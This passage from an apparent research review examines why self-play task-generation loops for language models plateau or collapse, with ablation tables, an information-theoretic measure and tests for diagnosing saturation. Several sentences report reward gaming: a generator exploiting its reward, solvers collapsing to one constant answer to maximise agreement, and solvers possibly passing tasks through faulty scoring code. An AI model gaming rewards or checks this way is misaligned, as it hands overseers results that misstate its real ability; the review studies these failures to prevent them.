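R-Quest checks for both flawed questions and repeated question types. Before self-play starts, the solver learns to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, and the generator loses reward if more than half of the solver's replies to a question are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the batch, and the question earns no difficulty reward if any of them is of the same type. A question whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time, compared with only 6% for a type that makes up 30%.

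| Version | Best average in rounds 1–5 | Later rounds, up to the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 51.9 in round ten |
| Without the novelty check | 51.0 | Mild decline, still above the base model |
| Without the validity check | 50.3 | Collapse |
| R-Zero (neither check) | 49.1 | 34.6 in round ten |

R-Quest and R-Zero used the same base model and both wrote mathematics questions, so R-Zero had not run out of useful questions when its scores fell. Its generator was writing a narrower range of questions, and more and more questions that made no sense. However, the 17-point gap between the two systems in round ten comes mostly from R-Zero's decline. R-Quest gained only 0.3 points after its best early round, which looks like another plateau.

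R-Quest also used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples that trained its solver to recognize flawed questions, and the solver continued to train on some of them in every round. Part of the validity check's benefit therefore comes from the stronger model's labels.

More variety did not always help the solver. When the frozen model compared each question with 16 others instead of eight, the share of round-four questions belonging to the five most common types fell from 30.0% to 16.8%, but the solver scored lower in every round. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter check blocked harder versions of familiar questions. A generator that returns to an old type may therefore still be making progress.

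### Admitting tasks and rewarding them

A validity check can keep a bad task out of the training data or change the reward for a task already in it. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these separately in *Survive or Collapse*, using Qwen3-4B-Base as both generator and solver. The generator wrote a short Python program and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. The gate on the training data admitted a program only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. Turning the gate off let in anything in a readable format.

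The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. The generator's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, with answers checked against either the true output or the output the generator had claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language they had invented, because the model had already been trained on a lot of Python and some Python programs have no single correct output (for example, the order in which a set prints can change between runs). The invented language has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid program in it gives exactly one integer. The table shows accuracy after training.

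| Gate | Solver's reward | Generator's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |
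| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, the gate determined the outcome whichever reward was used. Without it, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, and within about 200 steps its agreement was nearly perfect and its accuracy nearly zero. A solver rewarded for giving the true output also failed without the gate, because the training data filled up with programs that had no stable output.

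The invented language separates these two failures. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse without the gate, so familiarity with Python was not the cause. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting level, because no program could be ambiguous. The evidence that the gate helps a solver learn is weaker here. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could be due to chance.

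Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, using agreement and claimed outputs as rewards. When they let 5% through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its test accuracy on output prediction hardly changed. That test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, an average that included other kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level, so anyone tracking only the average would have missed the collapse.

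The gate prevented collapse but not a plateau. With the gate fully on, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly until step 440 by practising on stored tasks, and then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues call this a "proposer-capacity ceiling", meaning that the generator could no longer come up with new problems. Letting some failed programs through did not help, even when the researchers waited until step 150 to start.

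The low admission rate does not prove that the generator was at fault. Pu and colleagues write that the range of difficulty that suited the solver limited the pool. The rejected tasks may have been too easy, which would suggest a problem with the generator, or too hard, which could suggest a problem with the solver. The reward formula also makes no exception for tasks the solver never solves, so it may have encouraged the generator to write tasks useless for training. Separate counts of proposals with solve rates of 0 and 1 would narrow down the cause.

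### Rewarding unfamiliar problems

*OCNR* (2026) attributes the decline to generators that drift towards problems the solver has already practised. It trains a "Seen Detector" using only a store of past training problems. The detector compares the solver's internal representations of problems, not their wording. The method penalizes the generator for proposing any problem that the detector recognizes. According to the paper, this prevents the decline on mathematics and coding benchmarks and lets models improve for many more rounds.

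In the comparison by Li and colleagues, OCNR had little advantage. On Qwen3-4B-Base, its best average in five rounds was 49.6, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero and 49.8 for R-Diverse. On OctoThinker-3B, its best average was slightly below R-Zero's. But the best averages don't show whether a method declined after its peak, and OCNR is meant to prevent that decline.

OCNR's detector may also treat two problems as one if the solver represents them in much the same way, even if they require different skills. A weak solver could therefore make the supply of new problems look smaller than it is.

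*OpenSIR* rewards both difficulty and diversity. One model acts as generator and solver, starting with a single problem, "What is 1+1?". A new problem gets a higher reward if about 70% of the solver's answers agree, if the solutions are long, and if its embedding is far from that of the nearest problem in the archive. The difficulty reward drops to zero when agreement is below 50% or above 90%.

OpenSIR raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 25.6 to 29.6, compared with 27.2 for R-Zero and 26.7 for Absolute Zero. The OpenSIR paper also tested versions of the method with one feature changed.

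| Version of OpenSIR | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.6 |
| No diversity reward | 26.8 |
| Generator not trained | 25.9 |
| Difficulty reward starts at 30% agreement | 27.8 |
| Difficulty reward starts at 10% agreement | 26.0 |

Without the diversity reward, the number of distinct mathematical concepts in the problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328. When the generator was not trained, the solve rate varied about four times as much, and the solver hardly improved. Lowering the agreement threshold made the problems somewhat harder but much less reliable. GPT-5 confirmed the reference answers to 71% of problems at the 50% threshold but only 42% at the 10% threshold.

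During training, topics spread from arithmetic, algebra and geometry to calculus, optimization, trigonometry and statistics. Difficulty first fell and then rose. The current solver's agreement stayed near 0.7 throughout, but the original model's agreement on the same problems rose from 0.48 to 0.58 by step 80 and fell to 0.32 by step 200. Low agreement can also mean that problems are flawed, but human annotators found that the share of valid problems had risen from under half to 94%, so the problems very probably became harder.

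The main experiments stopped at step 200. In a single longer run, the average reached 33.5 at step 300 and stayed around 33 until step 500. By step 300 the problems had also become less varied in topic and difficulty, although the diversity reward was still in place. One possible reason is that the diversity reward gradually lost influence relative to the difficulty reward, because distances to the archive shrink as it grows.

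The solver's weaknesses can also narrow the generator's range of topics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made mistakes with powers, so its answers to valid problems about geometric series rarely agreed. One such problem had a solve rate of 0.125, far below the threshold. The generator received no difficulty reward for problems like this, so training did little to encourage more of them. On a chart of topics, this limit in the solver's ability would look as if the generator itself had narrowed.

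If adding a novelty reward makes a stalled loop start improving again, and nothing else changes, including the model and format, then useful tasks remained that the generator was failing to reach. R-Quest without its validity check comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since it differs from R-Zero mainly in its novelty check, and it reached a higher peak.

A novelty reward can show that there were more tasks to find at the first plateau, but not that the supply is unlimited. The novelty-only version of R-Quest later collapsed, and OpenSIR levelled off after 300 steps. The second plateau needs a separate explanation.

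### Structure for one model, noise for another

So far, "useful" has meant that the solver's scores went up. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to measure directly how much a model can learn from a set of tasks. They argue that loops plateau when they produce more data but no more learnable information.

Their measure comes from data compression. Someone who wants to transmit a set of tasks and answers can first send a program that captures the patterns, and then send whatever the program fails to predict. The best program $P^\star$ minimizes the total length:

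$$\text{total length}(P)=|P|-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 P(X)\bigr].$$

Here $X$ is the data, $|P|$ is the length of the program, and the second term is the number of bits needed for whatever the program fails to predict. Only programs that fit within a memory budget $C$ and a computing budget $T$ are allowed. The two parts of the minimum have names:

$$S=|P^\star|,\qquad H=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log_2 P^\star(X)\bigr].$$

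$S$ is the epiplexity, the amount of reusable structure this learner can extract. $H$ is the bounded entropy, the amount of information that still looks random to it.

An invented example shows how both depend on the learner. A generator writes 10,000 yes-or-no questions that all follow one hidden rule, which takes 3,000 bits to store. Without the rule, each answer takes one bit to store.

| Learner | Epiplexity $S$ | Bounded entropy $H$ |
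|---|---|---|
| Has room for only 1,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 |
| Has room for the rule | 3,000 | 0 |
| Already knows the rule | 0 | 0 |

The questions are identical in all three rows, but only the second learner gains anything from them. To the first, the answers look random. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the plateau comes from the solver's limited capacity. For the third, the questions are too easy, and the generator needs to produce a different kind. With only 2,000 questions, even the second learner would treat the answers as noise, because storing the rule would take more space than it saved.

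A limit on computing time can have the same effect as a limit on memory. If a task needs more reasoning than the system allows, the solver's attempt stops early and counts as a failure, even if a few thousand more words would have been enough.

To estimate epiplexity, Liu and colleagues train a model on the data and add up how much its loss falls:

$$\sum_{i}\bigl[\log_2 P_M(Z_i)-\log_2 P_i(Z_i)\bigr].$$

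$Z_i$ is a piece of text, $P_i$ is the model just before it first trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the model after training. A piece that takes 3 bits to encode under $P_i$ and 1 bit under $P_M$ adds 2 bits. Training stops where the total description length is smallest, with the remaining randomness estimated on held-out data.

One experiment measured epiplexity, the amount of learnable information, in Absolute Zero's three kinds of programming puzzle, in which the solver must find a program's input, its output or the program itself. Three models wrote the puzzles, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from them. Puzzles that required finding the program had by far the highest epiplexity, and stronger generators produced puzzles with higher epiplexity than weaker ones did. As solver size increased, epiplexity first rose and then fell.

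Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to large models memorizing the data instead of learning its structure. Another possibility is that the larger models, like the third learner in the example, already knew most of the patterns, in their case from earlier training on a great deal of code. The rise fits the claim that small models lack capacity, but the fall shows that a larger solver does not always find more to learn in the same tasks.

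In a second experiment, they ran Absolute Zero's self-play with a 3-billion-parameter model and measured epiplexity throughout. It fluctuated strongly instead of rising steadily, while the solver declined and the generator's puzzles became less varied. This is consistent with their theory. But the experiment included no loop in which epiplexity kept rising, so it does not show that a steady rise would have prevented the decline. They call the experiments diagnostic and say the measure is new and not yet widely validated. Epiplexity also counts structure that may be useless for the benchmarks.

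*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to training that continues after the learnable information is gone. Such training acts like self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Earlier theoretical work showed that repeated self-distillation progressively restricts what a model can express, which could be one reason some loops get worse instead of levelling off.

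### A shared knowledge boundary

If capacity limits the loop, larger models should stall later, and *Tool-R0* reports this pattern. In its self-play, a generator writes a user's request and a menu of software tools, and a solver has to make the correct tool calls. *Tool-R0* extended training to five iterations with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller models typically peaked around the third iteration, then levelled off or got slightly worse. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more slowly but was still improving at the end.

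The paper suggests that the small models had reached "a potential knowledge boundary", where the generator and solver had adapted to each other and neither could help the other improve further. The rewards fit this explanation, because by the second iteration the generator was earning about 0.98 in total reward and had little to gain by changing its tasks.

As in Absolute Zero, the larger model's progress shows that the task format still contained useful tasks, but the smaller solver was paired with a smaller generator. Tool-R0's design also gives a more specific reason why the generator and solver would share a limit. Before the solver trains, Tool-R0 keeps only tasks on which the solver's answers consistently agree with the generator's. If the generator can correctly answer a task that the solver never gets right, Tool-R0 drops the task, and the solver cannot learn from it.

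In a further experiment, the researchers took the model from each self-play iteration and trained it on ToolACE, an existing set of tool-use examples. After the third iteration, this produced a better model than either self-play or ToolACE alone. This suggests that the solver could still have learned more about using tools, and that the stall came at least partly from the tasks and answers the loop supplied.

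Model size doesn't always determine when progress stops. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, models repeatedly train on their own answers to selected problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 37.1 to 40.3 in three iterations and a 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6, but both then improved little or got worse. The paper attributes this to accumulated errors in the answers, which would affect models of any size.

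### Reward, gate or outside information

Researchers disagree about which part of the loop to fix. OpenSIR, OCNR and Self-Guided Self-Play all change the generator's reward. Self-Guided Self-Play, which Pu and colleagues describe as the closest system to their own, reports that the generator learned to exploit its reward, and adds a third role, the Guide, to score problems for relevance. Pu and colleagues argue that better rewards don't fix the underlying problem, because a reward for agreement can be highest on the worst tasks. They would first control what enters the training data.

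These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measure different failures. Pu and colleagues mainly explain collapse, and their gated runs still stagnated. The R-Quest ablations also suggest that the failures are different, since removing the validity check led to collapse and removing the novelty check led to a milder decline. A loop probably needs both checks, and the claim that a gate is sufficient holds only for stability.

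Liu and colleagues think that neither is enough for lasting progress, because a closed loop can use only the information already in the model's weights and so must keep finding new material outside. Closed loops do improve, at least for a while, and Liu and colleagues think this is because a model with limited computing power can turn information it already has into something it has yet to learn. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Similarly, a generator can run a program on an input, hide the input and ask the solver to find it from the output. The solver then has something to learn even though no new information has entered the loop.

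This also means that a closed loop can run for some time before it needs outside material, though the theory does not predict how long. Several systems already use outside material. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Few guides its generator with labelled examples, and SPICE writes questions and answers from documents. Liu and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection is enough, because its material also becomes routine. They want the generator to search for material that targets the solver's current weaknesses.

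Outside examples seem to make a generator's tasks more varied. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* compared sets of 1,000 generated requests by their Vendi scores, the effective number of distinct items. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. Prompts that drew on a whole set of existing instructions raised the score to 29.1. The instructions themselves scored 20.0, though there were only 175 of them, which may have kept their score down. A single example may not be enough, since OpenSIR ended up with similar problems and nearly the same scores whether it started from "What is 1+1?", a geometry problem or a competition problem.

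Outside data also improved OpenSIR's solver. When half the data in each training step came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written by people, the solver's average score reached 31.4, compared with 29.6 for OpenSIR alone and 28.3 for GSM8K alone. But GSM8K and ToolACE both supply correct answers as well as new questions, and either the answers or the questions could account for the gains. These experiments therefore do not show whether the loops lacked new tasks or reliable answers.

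## Tests that tell the explanations apart

A log of discovery rates and difficulty scores usually fits several of the five explanations. To narrow them down, an operator can change one part of the system and see whether the discovery rate recovers. A recovery is stronger evidence than no recovery. If a replacement generator also produces nothing new, for example, the operator may have chosen the wrong replacement.

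### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table assume that there is only one cause and that the operator changes only the part named on the left.

| Test | Task space exhausted | Generator narrowed | Solver at its limit | Harder tasks take longer | Measure at its ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger solver | No new tasks | Same kinds of task, solved more often | Harder tasks reappear | Tasks get solved sooner | Curve stays flat |
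| New generator or prompt | No new tasks | New tasks appear | More variety, nothing harder gets solved | Little change | Curve stays flat, but people see new tasks |
| Larger task encoding | New tasks appear | Little change | More variety, nothing harder gets solved | Little change | Curve stays flat, but people see new tasks |
| Outside material | Material repeats the archive | New tasks appear | More variety, nothing harder gets solved | Little change | Curve stays flat, but people see new tasks |
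| Plot against compute, then add more per task | No effect | No effect | Few extra tasks get solved | Rate recovers | No effect |
| Re-score the whole run | Proposals repeat the archive more | New batches also become repetitive | Difficulty and repetition stay level | Difficulty still rises | Second novelty measure still rises |
| Plant known tasks | Generator has found nearly all | Generator misses many | Solver fails the hard ones | Solver needs longer on the hard ones | Filter rejects them as repeats |

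No single test separates all five explanations. A stronger solver should help both when the old solver has reached its limit and when it learns slowly, so the operator also needs to give the old solver more compute to distinguish these cases.

Plotting against compute instead of iterations changes little if every iteration uses about the same amount of compute, as in POET. The operator should therefore also plot the compute used per solved task, and give some unsolved tasks more compute. A task that remains unsolved may still have needed more than it got.

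The operator re-scores a run by applying a fixed reference solver and a second novelty measure to everything the run saved. The second measure can also hit a ceiling. *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) argues that an open-ended system eventually moves outside any measure based on a current model of its behaviour, so research should focus on mechanisms instead. Hughes and colleagues disagree and consider measurement both possible and important. A second measure is still worth having for a single run because it can expose a ceiling in the first.

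### How a test can give the wrong answer

Replacing the solver may also change the generator. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a generator of programming problems whose prompt includes the error patterns of the solver it targets. Switching to a stronger solver would change that prompt, and the new prompt could lead to new tasks.

A new generator can bring new errors, such as faulty scoring code or a change of style that the novelty filter wrongly counts as a new task. That is one reason to check a sample by hand after a swap like the one in Automated Capability Discovery, which doubled the number of accepted tasks. The new generator may also miss the same tasks as the old one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents that different language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, so if swapping one for another produces no new tasks, that is weak evidence of exhaustion.

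The test is better when the new ideas come from a source less like the original generator. In *SailSearch* (2026), an AI agent searching for hard test cases for optimization algorithms had concluded that one kind of structure was the best available. A human challenged this conclusion and took the evidence to a second proposer, which suggested six approaches based on the design of error-correcting codes. The agent developed one of them into the final family of test cases. The search had stalled because of the generator, although the human's persistence may have mattered as much as the new ideas.

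Enlarging the encoding can fail to help even when the encoding is the limit. Ono Filho (2026), in *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search*, had language models write programs that construct a probability distribution on a grid of points. The best known score for this problem is 0.4007, but a small model stalled at 0.3816. Ono Filho then tried several changes:

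- A grid of 20,000 points instead of 5,000 lowered the small model's score to 0.3561.
- Stronger models reached between 0.387 and 0.390.
- Tripling the time allowed for each program added only 0.0002.
- Describing the structure of the record solution in the prompt made the small model's results worse (0.327 on average, compared with 0.352 without a hint).

According to a later analysis, the models fell short of the record because of the grid, rather than because they lacked an idea, as was first suspected. The best runs had already found the same type of structure as the record solution. The record score is a limit that no finite grid reaches, and hand-written solutions of that type scored only 0.3888 even with 4 million points.

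The finer grid had not helped the small model, perhaps because a larger grid is harder to search, but Claude Opus 5 scored 0.3897 on the finer grid and 0.3872 on the coarser one. Most of these figures come from single runs, and they concern solutions to one problem, not a supply of tasks. Still, they show that a test of one component can fail because another is too weak to benefit. Ono Filho recommends testing plateaus "rather than declaring them", and this case suggests changing two components together when changing each one alone has no effect.

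A larger encoding may also add tasks without adding anything to learn. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that an environment with infinitely many possible actions is open-ended only if the agent can keep acquiring useful information. When a larger encoding does revive a run, the operator should check that nothing else changed. Enhanced POET, for example, changed both its encoding and its algorithm.

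### A diagnosis with invented numbers

Suppose a system generates programming tasks and accepts a proposal if its wording differs enough from the archive and the solver passes it at least once. The discovery rate has fallen from 40% to 15%. The operator compares 2,000 early proposals with the latest 2,000. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Early | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 40% | 15% |
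| Reference solver's pass rate on 300 accepted tasks | 52% | 51% |
| Proposals that repeat a skill already in the archive | 30% | 32% |
| Proposals rejected although their skill is new | 30% | 53% |

For simplicity, the filter in this example never accepts a repeated skill, so the first, third and fourth rows add up to 100%.

Proposals repeat archived skills about as often as they did when the archive was smaller. If the task space were exhausted or the generator had narrowed, this repetition should have become more common. Instead, more proposals that require new skills are being rejected, either because the solver fails them or because the filter mistakes them for repeats when their wording is familiar.

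The operator now runs a stronger solver on the same 2,000 saved proposals, with the archive and the filter unchanged. The discovery rate recovers to 38%, and the system accepts 460 more tasks. Neither the generator nor the filter can have caused the recovery, because the proposals are the same and the filter compares only wording. The old solver's failures must have been keeping these tasks out. The reference solver passes only 24% of them, so they are also harder than the tasks in the archive.

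The old solver might still have learned the 460 tasks with more training. The archive's flat difficulty does not rule this out, because unsolved tasks never enter the archive. The operator therefore trains the old solver on these tasks with five times the usual budget. If it learns only 30, a capability limit is the best explanation, at least for this training method. If it learns 400, the solver just needed more training.

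The operator should also inspect some of the 460 tasks by hand, in case the stronger solver exploited faulty scoring code to pass them. Another 600 proposals with new skills remain rejected. They may be impossible, too hard for both solvers, or wrongly rejected by the filter. If the stronger solver had left the discovery rate at 15%, the next step would have been to test the filter.

The same replay could test Dai and colleagues' explanation of what happened at generation 45 of AC/DC, if the system saved the tasks it discarded.

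### Whether research topics had run out of ideas

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested exhaustion directly. They had groups of three to seven AI agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, discuss a machine-learning topic and write a research proposal. For each of 20 topics and each group size, they ran 50 separate discussions, which gave 5,000 proposals. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items.

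| Agents per group | Mean Vendi score of 50 proposals | Score per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.22 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 3.24 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

The score per agent fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues concluded that the agents' shared training and their pull towards consensus limited diversity, and that the topics had not run out of ideas. They rejected the explanation that each topic held only about three distinct ideas, which a group of three could already find, because the score rose from three agents to seven, by 7.4% on average and in 17 of the 20 topics (p < 0.0001). A topic's breadth, measured by its score with three agents, also did not predict how much its score grew (r = −0.14, p = 0.55).

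The increase is good evidence against a ceiling of exactly three, but weaker evidence against a somewhat higher one. Chen and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic, but the mean fell slightly between six agents and seven, as did the values for nine topics. A limit of about 3.4 would fit these averages as well as continued slow growth would.

The Vendi score also does not count ideas, since a score near 3 could come from three ideas repeated many times or from 50 different ideas in similar language. In a comparable condition with three agents, the average cosine similarity between proposals was 0.815. If every pair among 50 proposals had exactly that similarity, their Vendi score would be about 3.25.

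The score per agent is even less informative. Each score describes 50 proposals, however many agents discussed each one, so we have no reason to expect diversity to grow in proportion to the number of agents. If the Vendi score had stayed at 3.09 throughout, the score per agent would still have fallen to 0.44 with seven agents.

The correlation is weak evidence on whether narrow topics ran out first. If they did, broad topics should grow more, giving a positive correlation. With only 20 topics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.32, so a moderate positive correlation remains possible. Chance errors also bias the correlation downwards, because a topic that happens to score too high with three agents will appear to grow too little.

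The study's most important limitation is that it drew only 50 proposals per topic in each condition. Larger groups changed how the system generated proposals, but not how many it generated. To find out whether a topic can run out of new proposals, Chen and colleagues would have needed to keep one group size and draw thousands. Si and colleagues did this with a single model and got about 200 distinct ideas per 4,000 generated.

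Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a generator swap, is stronger evidence that the original groups of agents had not exhausted the topics. They replaced three agents running DeepSeek-V3 with one each running DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept the 20 topics and the 50 proposals per topic. The mean score rose by 0.648, to 3.40, and 19 of the 20 topics improved. Part of the gain may come from differences in the three models' writing styles.

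In a smaller version with five topics, the same kind of group showed no gain. But that group had only 25 proposals per topic, compared with 50 for the DeepSeek-only groups, and Vendi scores tend to be lower for smaller samples.

Chen and colleagues also re-scored five ways of organizing a group. With a second embedding model, the Vendi scores, which estimate the number of "effective" ideas, fell by between 22% and 32%, but the order hardly changed. The comparison between groups was thus fairly robust to the choice of embedding model. However, a measure of repeated phrases moved the groups without assigned roles from fourth place to last.

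### Letting the generator explore first

*Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a generator gets information from outside the model. The system, AutoPlay, writes tasks for agents that operate phone and computer applications. A model first explores each application, trying to reach screens it has not yet seen. The generator then receives the screenshots and actions, along with guidelines on what kinds of task to write. For example, if a calendar contains a meeting, the generator can write a task about moving it.

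AutoPlay and three alternatives each generated 5,000 tasks for Android phones, and the same solver attempted all of them. The last column gives the success rate of an agent trained on the successful attempts and tested on a separate benchmark, AndroidWorld.

| Task generator | Tasks solved | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPlay | 46.0% | 38.2% |
| AutoPlay without guidelines | 43.5% | 26.7% |
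| No exploration, written descriptions only | 21.3% | 28.8% |
| Exploration through a chain of short subtasks | 56.4% | 21.6% |

When the generator wrote tasks without first exploring the applications, the solver failed almost four-fifths of them. Many of these tasks were impossible because the generator had often invented details that the applications did not contain. The same solver passed more than twice as many tasks when the generator had explored the applications first. An operator who saw only the failure rate without exploration might wrongly conclude that the solver had reached its limit.

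A higher pass rate also does not always mean a better generator. The solver did best on tasks built from chains of short subtasks, but training on them produced the worst agent. Ramrakhya and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being easier and less varied. The guidelines barely changed the pass rate but improved the trained agent by 11.5 percentage points, so re-prompting can help even when the pass rate stays about the same.

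AutoPlay's advantage over the version without exploration may come partly from having more training data, since it produced about 2,300 successful attempts compared with about 1,070. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because the chains of subtasks produced about 2,800. The evidence that exploration increased variety is less clear. Ramrakhya and colleagues sorted the tasks into hand-defined categories and found similar distributions with and without exploration. The clearest difference was in feasibility, especially for tasks involving editing, deleting or looking up data in an application.

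The AutoPlay experiment shows that an operator should check whether tasks are possible before attributing failures to the solver. It does not show that exploration would revive a stalled generator, because AutoPlay was not recovering from a plateau. In self-play, adding a novelty reward has improved stalled loops without outside material, so a recovery after adding outside material does not prove that the loop needed it.

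### Planting known tasks

To plant tasks, an operator collects perhaps 100 valid tasks, hides them from the generator, and later counts how many of them the generator has produced. This resembles capture–recapture, with the hidden tasks as one sample and the generator's output as the other. The operator can also submit the hidden tasks to the novelty filter and the solver to see whether the filter rejects them or the solver fails them.

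Security researchers use a similar test. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a system that searches web applications for a common type of security flaw. The researchers gave it old versions of applications with publicly known flaws, but withheld the disclosures and the later fixes. The system found the known flaw in 36% of the applications and at least one real flaw in 49%. Likewise, a generator that misses a planted task may still have found other good ones.

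Planted tasks must also be a fair test. *CatchBench* (2026) sets five conditions for planting faults in records of AI agents' work, and they can be adapted to tasks:

- Each planted task belongs to a documented kind.
- A trivial check cannot pick it out.
- It statistically resembles the system's ordinary tasks.
- The rule for deciding whether the generator has found it does not depend on the novelty filter under test.
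- People confirm that it is valid.

Planting more tasks also makes the estimate more precise. If a generator finds 36 of 100 planted tasks, the standard error of that share is about 5 percentage points. With only 16 planted tasks and the same share found, it would be about 12.

The main weakness is the choice of tasks. People tend to plant tasks they can easily think of, and a language model trained on human writing can probably produce those too. A generator might find 95 of 100 planted tasks and still miss most unusual tasks. Famous puzzles are especially poor choices because the generator may have memorized them. A low recovery rate is more informative than a high one because it shows that the generator has missed valid tasks.

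### What a claim of saturation should disclose

Researchers who analyse interviews also have to decide when further interviews will add nothing new. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) propose reporting three settings. The base size is the number of interviews used to find the initial themes. The run length is the number of later interviews checked for new themes. The threshold is the largest acceptable ratio of new themes to themes in the base, such as 5%. They warn that meeting the threshold does not guarantee saturation.

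For a task generator, the discovery rate that a given threshold allows depends on the size of the base. Suppose the base contains 400 distinct tasks and the run covers the next 200 proposals. A threshold of 5% allows 20 new tasks, a discovery rate of 10%. If the base contains 4,000 tasks, the same threshold allows 200 new tasks, so the run would count as saturated even if every proposal were new.

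A plateau needs to be defined just as precisely. *From Search to Signal* (2026), which studies an evolutionary search for heuristics, counts a plateau only when the best score stays exactly the same for at least 100 consecutive groups of attempts. It reports results inside and outside plateaus separately, and identifies the runs that had no plateau.

A report that a task generator has saturated should disclose:

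- the novelty measure, the threshold, the base size, the run length and the definition of a plateau, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the curve;
- the number of raw proposals, with separate counts for those rejected as invalid, too easy, never solved or too similar;
- the novelty filter's error rates, and how people checked them;
- difficulty according to fixed reference solvers, and repetition according to a measure that the system did not use as a reward;
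- the exact generator, prompt, solver and task format, and the compute spent per solved task;
- every intervention, including those that changed nothing, with the number of repeated runs and anything else that changed at the same time;
- the share of planted tasks that the generator found, and who chose them.

Researchers should also state how far their claim of exhaustion extends. They may be able to list every task in a small finite format and check that none remains, but no test can prove exhaustion in an unbounded format, because a new task could still appear after any number of proposals without one. In that case, they can report that a particular generator, with a particular prompt and solver, produced fewer than a stated number of new tasks in its last 10,000 proposals, and that the changes they tried did not bring the rate back up.
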